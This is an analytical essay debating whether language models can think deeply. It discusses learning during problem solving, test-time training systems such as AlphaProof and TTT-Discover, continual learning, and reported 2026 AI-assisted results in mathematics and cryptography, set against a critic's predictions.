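Scott Alexander parodied critics of language models by pointing out how limited human thinking can be. Many people, for example, quickly say that a pound of bricks weighs more than a pound of feathers. Lunt replied that people make mistakes when they underestimate how much thought a problem needs, but "can switch into higher gear if needed". The higher gear could be slow, careful thinking, which Lunt accepted models "can kind of also do", or deep thinking, which Lunt said they can't.

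The reply is right that almost anyone who stops to think will answer the question about bricks correctly, and the same goes for the one about Moses and the ark. So these mistakes show how people read by default rather than the best they can do. GPT-4's failures on shuffled alphabets should be interpreted the same way, because it answered without writing out its reasoning.

But people's higher gear is less reliable than Lunt implies. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered university students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to standard reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem and a version of the card task. The students spent about 40% longer on the problems but did only slightly better, if at all. Extra effort doesn't help much if people can't see what is wrong with their first answer.

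A hint about where to look often helps more than effort does. Such hints helped people with the tumour problem, Claude with the sliding puzzle and the stronger models in Li and colleagues' experiment. Lunt's claim is more plausible for longer work, where a person can come back the next day, find that two beliefs conflict and change one of them permanently.

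## Can a language model learn while it works on a problem?

A language model can learn from text it reads and writes during a task, and a few research systems also update a model's weights on the problem being solved. These systems have proved Olympiad problems and beaten mathematical records set using models with fixed weights. But nearly all models people use in late 2026 finish a task with the same weights they started with, and most systems that update weights reset them before the next problem.

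### Two abilities in place of depth

The commenter who disliked the terms "shallow" and "deep" preferred to say that models lack knowledge integration and learning while problem solving. A blog post from around the time of GPT-4.5, *What LLMs lack*, describes both. Knowledge integration fails when a model has learned something in one area but can't use it in another. For example, the post says a model might beat a person at chess but couldn't teach them, because most of what it says about a game is nonsense. Learning while problem solving is knowledge integration during a task. If a problem needs a representation far from anything learned in training, a model with frozen weights supposedly has no way to build it gradually.

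The post lists eight abilities that language models are weak at, including planning and memory, and proposes that people need consciousness for all of them. Some theories hold that consciousness combines information into a coherent whole, and the post gives two reasons why transformers do this badly. First, the vector that determines the next token has only a few thousand entries, or perhaps a few tens of thousands, while the brain networks that hold what we are conscious of probably contain hundreds of millions of neurons. Second, information arrives split into tokens. GPT-2 could translate between major languages after seeing very little translated text because "dog", "chien" and "Hund" can share a representation, but a chess move and a sentence about chess don't correspond as closely.

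The comparison of sizes understates the information available to the model, because attention also uses the key-value cache, which in GPT-3 would hold billions of numbers for a text of a thousand tokens. The argument about tokens is better, and it fits the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same internal features in English, French and Chinese.

One commenter objected that short-term memory and learning don't really require conscious attention. They thought "cognitive control" was a better common theme, and that steady improvement in it made a difference in kind less likely. Another had seen models correctly explain why an approach was failing and then try it again. The lesson was already in the model's context, so writing a lesson down isn't always enough for a model to learn it. A third suggested training models for this directly, with one model describing a skill in words,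 another trying to learn it from the description, and both rewarded for how well the learner did.

### Learning by thinking

People can learn without receiving new information. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives the example of someone who knows that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is best avoided on Wednesdays, but hasn't yet concluded that they should avoid it today. Other cases take more work. Students who explain a text to themselves learn more from it, especially for problems that go beyond the text. In another study, thought experiments about force and motion led people to give conflicting answers, and afterwards they were less likely to accept a common misconception.

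Lombrozo argues that thinking can add to what a person knows because information has to be in a form the person can use. For example, XLVIII times XIX is hard to work out until someone rewrites it as 48 times 19, although the rewriting adds no information. Nobody has the time or memory to work out every consequence of a fact on first learning it, so people work out some of them later, when they need them.

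Language models can also learn while they work on a problem. When asked whether 420 is 60% of 700, GPT-4 answered no, multiplied 700 by 0.6 to show why, got 420 and corrected its answer. Models have also done better on new problems after making up and solving three to five related examples, though the improvement was sometimes small.

Lombrozo counts such cases as learning because the model reaches a conclusion it didn't have before. The critic's idea of learning while problem solving is more demanding because it involves gradually building a representation of a complex problem. GPT-4's correction also left its weights unchanged, so it could make the same mistake in the next conversation.

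### Einstein, Elvis and three presidents

Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), taught people and models the same new material. They made up rankings of five famous Americans by chess skill, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley and Kennedy, from best to worst. Learners marked statements about neighbours in the ranking as true or false, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. With this ranking, "Lincoln is better than Einstein" would be true and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein" false.

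The test covered all ten pairs, in both orders. Some questions, such as whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln, reversed a statement the learner had seen. Others, such as whether Lincoln is better than Presley, required combining several statements.

Seventy-two people went through the eight statements 20 times, with feedback after each answer and breaks for arithmetic. Han and McClelland analysed the test results of the 54 who had learned the statements well. They also taught the statements to three open models with 67 or 70 billion weights, in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, in which an algorithm adjusted the model's weights over 75 passes through the statements. The second was to put the statements and their correct answers into the prompt five times, without changing the weights.

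The models learned the statements fastest from the prompt, passing 90% accuracy within two repetitions. People took ten on average, and fine-tuning took 35. But people did best on the test, scoring 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley and 86% when it put Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. They remembered every original statement but did no better than chance when a question reversed one. Models with the statements in the prompt did better than the fine-tuned ones but still worse than people, even when they reasoned in writing first.

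Many people worked out the whole ranking without being told to. Of the 54, 29 reported having it in mind to a high degree while learning. During the test, people who relied on a ranking scored about ten points higher than the others and answered faster. When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the finished ranking as a single line of text, it answered almost every question correctly, so it could use a ranking that it hadn't formed itself.

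This is good evidence that people sometimes reorganise what they are learning when these models don't. But nearly half of the people didn't report doing it during the learning stage, and leaving out the quarter who learned poorly probably raised the human average. People could also think between statements, while fine-tuning gave the models no chance to. None of the three models was a reasoning model, and all date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model given a chance to prepare for the test might well write out the ranking.

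### Learning from notes

Anything a model learns from its prompt is lost once that text is no longer in its context. An agent can keep information for longer by saving notes. For example, it can store a user's favourite colour in a database and look it up months later.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for new solutions by building on its earlier attempts. A language model proposes a solution, a program scores it, and the system stores the result. The system then puts promising attempts into new prompts so that the model can improve on them. AlphaEvolve used this method to improve a known limit in a problem posed by Paul Erdős. When the numbers from 1 to 2*n* are split into two equal groups, some difference between a number in one group and a number in the other must occur fairly often. The problem is to find how few times the most common difference can occur, as a fraction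 of *n*. The best upper limit that people had proved was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924.

The model's weights don't change during this process. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a student who keeps guessing at an assignment but never takes in the ideas behind it.

### Training on a single problem

Updating a model's weights while it is in use is called test-time training. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 paper on image recognition by Yu Sun and colleagues. Before classifying a damaged picture, their network updated its weights by training to predict how far the picture had been rotated.

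*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that does something similar for mathematics. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A transformer with 3 billion weights suggests the next step and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to explore possible proofs.

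If a long search fails, AlphaProof trains on the problem. A Gemini language model writes variants of it, including simpler cases, generalisations, analogies and possible intermediate results. Further rounds of variation bring the total to hundreds of thousands of related problems. A copy of AlphaProof's network tries to prove or disprove them, and an algorithm adjusts the copy's weights using the attempts that Lean accepts. The copy periodically retries the original problem and stops once it has a proof.

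Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (leaving out geometry) and from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. They measured computation in days, hours or minutes of work by one of Google's AI chips:

| Method and average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
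| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of training on each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

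The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning, because 50 days of training uses 100 times as much computation as 12 hours of search. Lengthening the search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, had already added about 10 percentage points on the Olympiad problems. If each further doubling had helped as much, 50 days of search would have solved about 52% of them, nearly as many as training did. The same calculation for the Putnam problems gives 48%, slightly more than training achieved. But gains from search usually shrink as it gets longer, so the training probably did help.

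TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trains OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on one problem for 50 rounds. In each round, the model writes 512 solutions, usually building on earlier ones, and a program scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts a small set of added weights to make the best kinds of solution more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to get a high average score, but a discovery takes only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore trains the model to maximise the logarithm of the average of *e*^(*βR*), where *R* is a solution's score and a larger *β* gives more weight to the best solutions. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.1 nine times out of ten and 1 the tenth time. The second averages only 0.19, so ordinary training would favour the first. With *β* = 10, TTT-Discover's objective is 6 for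 the first strategy and 7.7 for the second, so its training favours the second.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues lowered the limit in Erdős's problem to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Their model's program for a standard calculation took 2,198 microseconds on one type of graphics processor, compared with 4,531 for the best program written by a person. In a past programming contest, the model beat the best human score by only about 0.01%. Each run cost about $500.

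The comparison with AlphaEvolve isn't controlled, because the two systems used different language models. The trained model's solutions to the graphics problem improved over the 50 rounds, but some of that improvement may have come from starting from better solutions found in earlier rounds, which a frozen model can also do.

In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang and Qu (2026) trained only a small model, which proposed changes of strategy. A stronger model with frozen weights turned the proposals into complete solutions. On four tasks, including packing shapes and speeding up a program, these solutions beat the best ones in earlier papers. So a system may only need to learn which strategies to try, if a more capable model can carry them out.

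A language model can even edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its weights, its marked answers to practice problems, and tools for running code and testing changes, but blocked it from using a training algorithm. In the best session, the model's edit raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. At least some of the gain came from finishing more answers. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, and the edited model answered correctly. This repair is useful, but it doesn't mean the model learned any new mathematics. In five of the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew its edit. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and one model's accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

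### Running AI the way AlphaGo Zero was trained

Lunt expected that an AI capable of deep thinking, one that runs the way AlphaGo Zero was trained, would need a new architecture and about as much computation as training a modern AI.

AlphaProof comes close to running this way. It trains on variants of the problem with an adapted version of the algorithm behind AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and learns from its own attempts. It did this at the 2024 Olympiad, a year before Lunt wrote. Its network is a transformer, so this didn't require a new architecture. The training takes fifty chip-days per problem, which is a lot but far less than the roughly 80,000 that AlphaProof's main training took. Lunt put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero in the millions of dollars, while a run of TTT-Discover costs about $500.

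These systems can learn with so few resources partly because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, they start with a trained model. Lunt could argue that the earlier training had already supplied most of the insights, but human researchers also start with prior knowledge.

Lunt also wanted an AI that could do this for arbitrary problems, and these systems can't. AlphaProof needs Lean to check its proofs, and TTT-Discover needs a program that scores each solution. Problems such as writing good laws have no such check. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge another limit: competition problems use a fixed stock of mathematical concepts, while research mathematicians also have to create new ones.

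### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a model can't acquire continual learning by imitation. In his example, developers train a transformer on records of another network learning to play the video game Breakout over a million updates, then freeze the transformer's weights and have it play. Byrnes thinks the transformer could imitate the other network at a particular stage of its training, but couldn't keep improving as that network did.

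The other network improved by changing its weights, while the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only what it can compute from its context. Byrnes thinks training a transformer to predict moves won't produce a complete second learning algorithm that runs inside it for millions of steps. A written chain of thought doesn't change this.

Byrnes also distinguished building new knowledge from keeping track of information. No system of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without 20 years of practice. Byrnes likewise doubted that a model could understand and extend a completely new science just from a textbook in the prompt.

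One commenter replied that an agent with a database can keep acquiring and using facts, and thought it arbitrary not to call this continual learning. Another asked why the argument was about imitation when developers also train models by reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted to being "a bit sloppy" and extended the claim to any training after which the model's weights are frozen.

Another commenter agreed that context alone was not enough, but said this view had made their predictions worse. They now leaned towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, would be enough. Someone else pointed to a February 2026 method from Sakana AI, in which a second network produces a small weight update directly from a document. Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning either.

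A transformer with unlimited room to write could in principle carry out any learning algorithm, so Byrnes's argument has to be about what is practical. The argument is plausible as a practical claim, because writing out millions of weight updates would be far too slow. But it doesn't apply to AlphaProof, because a separate training algorithm changes AlphaProof's weights.

Byrnes also believes that language models can't come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights on their own. That claim matters more for what models can eventually do, but Byrnes didn't defend it in the discussion. When a commenter brought up a new system for proving theorems, Byrnes replied that it relied on the proof-checking software Lean, whereas people did mathematics long before such software existed.

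### Learning that lasts

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. AlphaProof and TTT-Discover learn while working on a problem but lack this ability, because they go back to the general model for the next one. Each session in which Qwen3.5 edited itself also began with the original weights, so its edits didn't carry over from one session to the next. A mathematician who spends three days on a problem, by contrast, takes what they learned into later work.

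Developers don't keep every update partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network has already learned. *Prosaic Continual Learning* adds that a day's work may provide only enough useful data for a very small update. It also argues that a long context and good written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Agents that keep notes already work this way, and their developers periodically train new models. Notes work well for remembering a client's preferences or why an earlier attempt failed, but they are a poor substitute for practice when a skill is hard to put into words.

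Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about updating weights. The October 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, introduced the pair's new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from experience. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few little-used parts of a network. But he and his colleagues developed it mainly for a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so its success there doesn't establish that it would stop a large language model from forgetting.

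## Have language models produced new insights?

New insight is the kind of depth Lunt cares about most, and the evidence about it has changed a lot since 2025. Language models have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Specialists who have studied the solutions tend to describe them as surprising combinations of known ideas, so the dispute is now mostly over whether such a combination counts as an insight.

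### Lunt's test

By Lunt's test, a solution is evidence of deep thinking only if the problem was not simple, the solver had not memorised the answer, and no insight from similar problems had made the problem easy. Outsiders can rarely check the last two conditions. A fixed list of test questions also becomes less reliable over time, because the questions and their answers end up in the training data of later models.

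Open research problems avoid much of this trouble. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found, and a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades is unlikely to be simple. The model may still have borrowed the insight, which specialists can check for by reading the solution, though even they can find this hard. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes looking for the new idea in one of OpenAI's proofs. Yuen found it in a transformation that lines up a set of quantum states, but was still hoping to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar. The paper had introduced the transformation deep in its fourth section, as if it were obvious.

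People can also fail to recognise a new idea. A commenter on *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”* gave the example of DeepDream, an early image program whose pictures were unlike anything people had made before. The commenter couldn't recall anyone crediting it with inventing a style.

### Randomly generated games

Lunt proposed inventing games that no model could have read about. Each position is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so a game with *n* = 50 has about 10¹⁵ positions. The players take turns choosing 0 or 1, and a small set of rules determines the next position from the current one and the chosen move. The model has to work out whether the first player can force a win within a certain number of moves. Lunt expected a program trained like AlphaGo Zero to do very well at these games. But AlphaGo Zero learned to play well, which is easier than proving who wins.

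Lunt explained in an appendix to *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* why the plan didn't work out. If every position had its own random rules, the game would be like chess with pieces that moved differently on every board, and there would be nothing to learn. Lunt wanted short rules that lead to rich strategy, and thought of measuring richness by the length of the shortest description of the best strategy. No program can measure this for every game. Suppose the players spell out a text one letter at a time and win by completing "abababab". The best strategy is then just a description of that text. A program that could always find the shortest description of a strategy could therefore find the shortest description of any text, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

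Lunt warned that this argument was probably wrong somewhere. Its main problem is the measure it uses. Any finite game with short rules also has a short description of perfect play, which is "follow every line to the end and choose the best move". By that measure, even chess has hardly any strategy. Chess is rich because nobody can carry out that description in a reasonable time. A measure with a time limit would capture this, and a program could in principle compute it, though slowly.

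A designer could also skip the measuring, train a program on each game by self-play, and keep the games where practice improves its play. Verma and colleagues did something close to this with games that o1 wrote. Lunt accepted that games would be much easier to generate if they all shared some structure, such as a grid, but then a model could reuse what it knows about grids.

One commenter instead suggested a puzzle with a row of *n* items and three operations: A reverses the whole row, B reverses all but the last two items, and C reverses all but the last three. The task is to find a sequence of operations that restores the original order for every *n*, without using the same operation twice in succession. Grok 4, a model from xAI, searched through sequences and found nothing useful.

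One observation makes the puzzle easy. A followed by B moves almost every item two places in one direction, while C followed by B moves almost every item one place in the other. The sequence ABCBCB therefore leaves all but four items where they were. Those four move in a cycle, so repeating the sequence four times, for a total of 24 operations, puts everything back. There are about 25 million permitted sequences of that length, far too many to write out in a chain of thought. This is a small example of what Lunt means by a critical insight, and anyone can check the answer.

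### Lunt's prediction

In 2025, Lunt predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still not be able to tell novel funny jokes, write clever prose, come up with great business ideas, invent products that people want or make important scientific breakthroughs, "except by accident". Lunt also expected people to broadly agree by then that language models were reaching a plateau.

Others held similar views. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, replied that models might already be able to tell novel funny jokes. He also had doubts about the prose, but otherwise agreed with that part of the list.

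The prediction about breakthroughs failed in mathematics more than a year early, which surprised even people who follow AI closely. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 just before one appeared, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Many of them don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Mathematical results are weak evidence about whether models can produce new jokes or business ideas.

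### The results of 2026

| Month | Result | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of a conjecture about points at distance one | An OpenAI model working alone |
| July | An attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures | Claude and one researcher, in 60 hours |
| August | A new result about the Riemann zeta function | About 60 copies of Claude, in a day and a half |
| September | Proof that the standard equations for fluids can break down | An OpenAI model, using an approach from two mathematicians |
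| October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | An OpenAI model, mostly with one prompt per problem |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude and one mathematician, in about six weeks |
| November | Four papers on lattice cryptography | An internal Claude model |
| December | Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | An internal OpenAI model |

The October results are the best evidence against the claim that language models produce new insights "by accident", because the model succeeded on too many problems for every success to be a fluke. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. It then posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems, so the model made progress on about one problem in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign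 error.

Anthropic calls the August result an "unintended byproduct" of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis. After a staff member asked it to try again, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of small programs. Claude at first expressed doubt about its finding and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The proof came three months later.

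HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys and cost about $100,000 to find. Each additional bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

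The main November result in cryptography is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its running time is between polynomial and exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm doesn't break the current US standards but expects the attack to improve.

The December result concerns "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not without creases. The conjecture was that none exist. GeekRadar reported that OpenAI's model constructed some and that the main result has a proof in Lean.

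### Points at distance one

The May result is the easiest to examine for a new idea. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement known was a square grid, scaled so that a distance shared by many pairs becomes the unit. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, so such a point has 32 others at a distance of √1,105. Careful choice of these numbers makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

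These sums of squares are related to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The number 5 is prime among ordinary whole numbers but factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) among the Gaussian integers. More factors of this kind give a point more neighbours at the same distance. As OpenAI explains, the model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries can produce many more pairs. It used known tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

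The mathematician Will Sawin estimates that the improvement is about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder. If that compounds, an arrangement with a million times as many points gains about 22%. The improvement refutes the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed gain per doubling. The exact maximum number of pairs is still unknown, because the best upper limit, from 1984, is much higher.

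Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* includes two mathematicians' remarks about the proof. Timothy Gowers, in comments OpenAI had requested, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to deserving a place in a top journal. Daniel Litt called the new proof the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously up to then.

vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, a blog post about the proof, stresses that every technique in it already existed and that only the combination was new. But Lunt had predicted that models would struggle to connect distant subjects. Here a model connected algebraic number theory to a problem in geometry, and by OpenAI's account the connection came as a great surprise to mathematicians.

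### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes up to a million, 130 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis implies that for primes up to *X* this error never grows much faster than √*X*, which is 1,000 when *X* is a million. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows a larger error, as long as it stays below some fixed power of *X* with an exponent less than one, such as *X* to the power 0.99.

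OpenAI's October manuscripts included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker one. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. It drew partly on techniques developed by Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

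The full proof followed in November. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude. Their timeline starts on October 6 with an idea from OpenAI's release and ends on November 16. Alpöge says the argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's simple 1969 proof for a related problem, which has polynomials in place of whole numbers.

Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a function that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated 100 times, there can be at most ten points. The repeats, called multiplicity, are why the limit is so low. Mathematicians check for them using derivatives, which whole numbers don't have, so it was hard to see what could replace multiplicity in the original problem.

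Alpöge had combined two ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified setting, and guided the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. This led Alpöge and Claude to theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift could replace one repeat. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

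Much of the later work relied on a branch of mathematics that Alpöge admits he has little mastery of, and near the end Claude was far ahead of him. The proof is weaker evidence than the May and October results of what a model can do alone, but it is strong evidence that Claude contributed ideas as well as calculations.

Nobody doubts that the proof is correct. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people still need to check that the statement in Lean matches the real hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains why the Lean statement does match, and reports that two independently written checking programs accepted the proof. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000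 lines.

Specialists can't yet say much about how original the proof is, because they are still trying to understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not itself prove.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight and understanding, and that these proofs don't. That is reasonable to want from mathematics, but Lunt's question is different. A solver can have an insight and explain it badly, and readers may find it later, as they are doing with OpenAI's October proof.

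### Would human discoveries pass?

Someone who shares Lunt's view could reply that the models only recombined known methods, so their solutions fail the third condition. A good deal of evidence supports the first of these claims. Besides the cases above, Scientific American reports that the September proof about fluids used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

The second half doesn't follow, at least not for the May result. The third condition excludes an insight that makes the problem much easier. Experts had the important number theory tools for about 60 years without solving Erdős's problem. The difficult part was seeing that the tools applied, which the model did. Lunt's own definitions also describe deep thinking as making new connections.

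The September proof is a less clear case, because the borrowed approach was developed for problems of the same kind. But Grigori Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 has a similar history, and few people would call his work shallow. Perelman followed a programme that Richard Hamilton had started 20 years earlier, and added important ideas of his own. He later turned down a million-dollar prize, partly because he thought Hamilton deserved as much credit as he did.

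Charles Darwin knew what breeders could achieve by selection, and took the idea of a struggle for existence from the economist Thomas Malthus. Combining these existing ideas was still one of the great insights in science. Most research is far more conventional. In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers to see which journals they cited together. The most influential papers mostly drew on familiar combinations, with a few unusual ones added.

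A stricter standard would require a new concept, such as Georg Cantor's idea that some infinite sets are larger than others. The May and October proofs wouldn't meet it, and the Riemann proof is too poorly understood to judge. Most professional mathematicians wouldn't meet it either, so it can't be used to argue that people think deeply and models don't.

Critics also call the models' method brute force, because dozens of copies may try hundreds of things. This is an odd objection for anyone who accepts Lunt's account, in which deep thinking is itself a laborious and partly random search for an idea that makes the rest easy.

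### Choosing experiments

In most sciences, researchers can't check an idea with a proof, so they have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them in every case. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

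This is evidence against Lunt's prediction that AI would not outperform most AI researchers by the end of 2027, though only for one part of their job. It is weaker evidence of insight, because a model could choose good experiments by applying rules of thumb from the research it has read, which Lunt would call shallow.

### Daydreaming

People sometimes have ideas about problems they aren't working on. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern suggested that language models lack breakthroughs partly because nothing happens in them between questions. The proposal is still interesting, though the results of 2026 have since made the premise that models lack breakthroughs out of date.

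Gwern's program picks two pieces of stored knowledge at random and asks a model for a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the program saves the good ideas. Gwern thinks pairs may be enough because a saved combination of two ideas can later be paired with a third. The method relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, as with puns.

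Daydreaming would waste nearly all the computation it used. A store of 100,000 notes has about five billion pairs, and a single model would need almost 160 years to go through them at one pair per second. Gwern guessed that daydreaming might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use and thought only researchers and other demanding users would pay for it.

The scoring may be a bigger problem than the cost. If the second model approved one bad idea in a thousand, it would let through about five million. Lean can catch these mistakes in mathematics, but no comparable tool exists for business ideas or analogies. *Daydream // Residue* (2026), a small project that runs a version of Gwern's loop on a collection of notes, reports that most runs produce nothing.

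The 2026 results suggest that models don't need to daydream to solve a problem somebody gives them. Daydreaming might matter more for noticing questions that nobody has asked. In nearly all the cases above, people chose the problem, and the August result is the main exception.

### Does the unconscious mind solve problems?

Gwern's argument, like Lunt's first definition of deep thinking, assumes that people search for ideas unconsciously. In one famous story, Henri Poincaré, who posed the original conjecture about spheres, recalled that the key to a problem about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, thinking about something else.

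Incubation is psychologists' term for the benefit of putting a problem aside. In 2009, Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined the results of 117 studies and found that breaks helped on average, though the effect was fairly small and varied a lot between tasks. It was larger when people had to produce many different ideas than when a problem had one answer.

There is less support for claims that the unconscious mind does better than deliberate thought. In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four imaginary cars after reading 12 facts about each. People who solved anagrams for four minutes before choosing did better than people who spent the time thinking about the cars. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with 399 people, under the conditions thought most likely to produce the effect, and found no advantage for distracted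 people. They also reviewed the earlier studies and found that the effect appeared only in those with too few participants to be reliable.

The evidence that mind-wandering helps people find new ideas is similarly mixed. In 2012, Benjamin Baird and colleagues had 145 people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Those who then did an easy task, which let their minds wander, improved by about 40% when they returned to the same objects, while those who rested or did a demanding task hardly improved. Samuel Murray and colleagues later failed to reproduce the benefit of mind-wandering in two studies.

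Breaks can also help without any unconscious search. In 1989, Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people word-and-picture puzzles with misleading clues. After a break, people solved more puzzles and remembered fewer clues, which suggests that forgetting a bad approach helped them. A language model can get that benefit more easily than a person, by starting again without its earlier attempt in the prompt.

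## Is depth one property or several?

Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but unless its developers train it on that work, it keeps only text from the experience. This counts as deep thinking if the term means finding new ideas, but not if it means learning from a problem. A term that allows both verdicts may not be a very good one, as a commenter on Lunt's first post suspected in 2025, before any of these results.

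### The objection

The commenter was not sure how "fruitful" the terms shallow and deep were. Lunt's "deep thinking" looked to the commenter like knowledge integration and learning while problem solving, and failures in these two abilities call for different fixes. A model that knows two facts but can't combine them may need training that represents both in the same form. A model that can't build up a picture of a new problem may need a way to update its weights. A model that runs out of steps may just need more room to write. An engineer who is told only that a model "can't think deeply" doesn't know which of these fixes to try.

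The commenter also thought that Lunt's explanation was based on a misunderstanding of how language models work, and that the models are too narrow, which is the opposite of Lunt's diagnosis.

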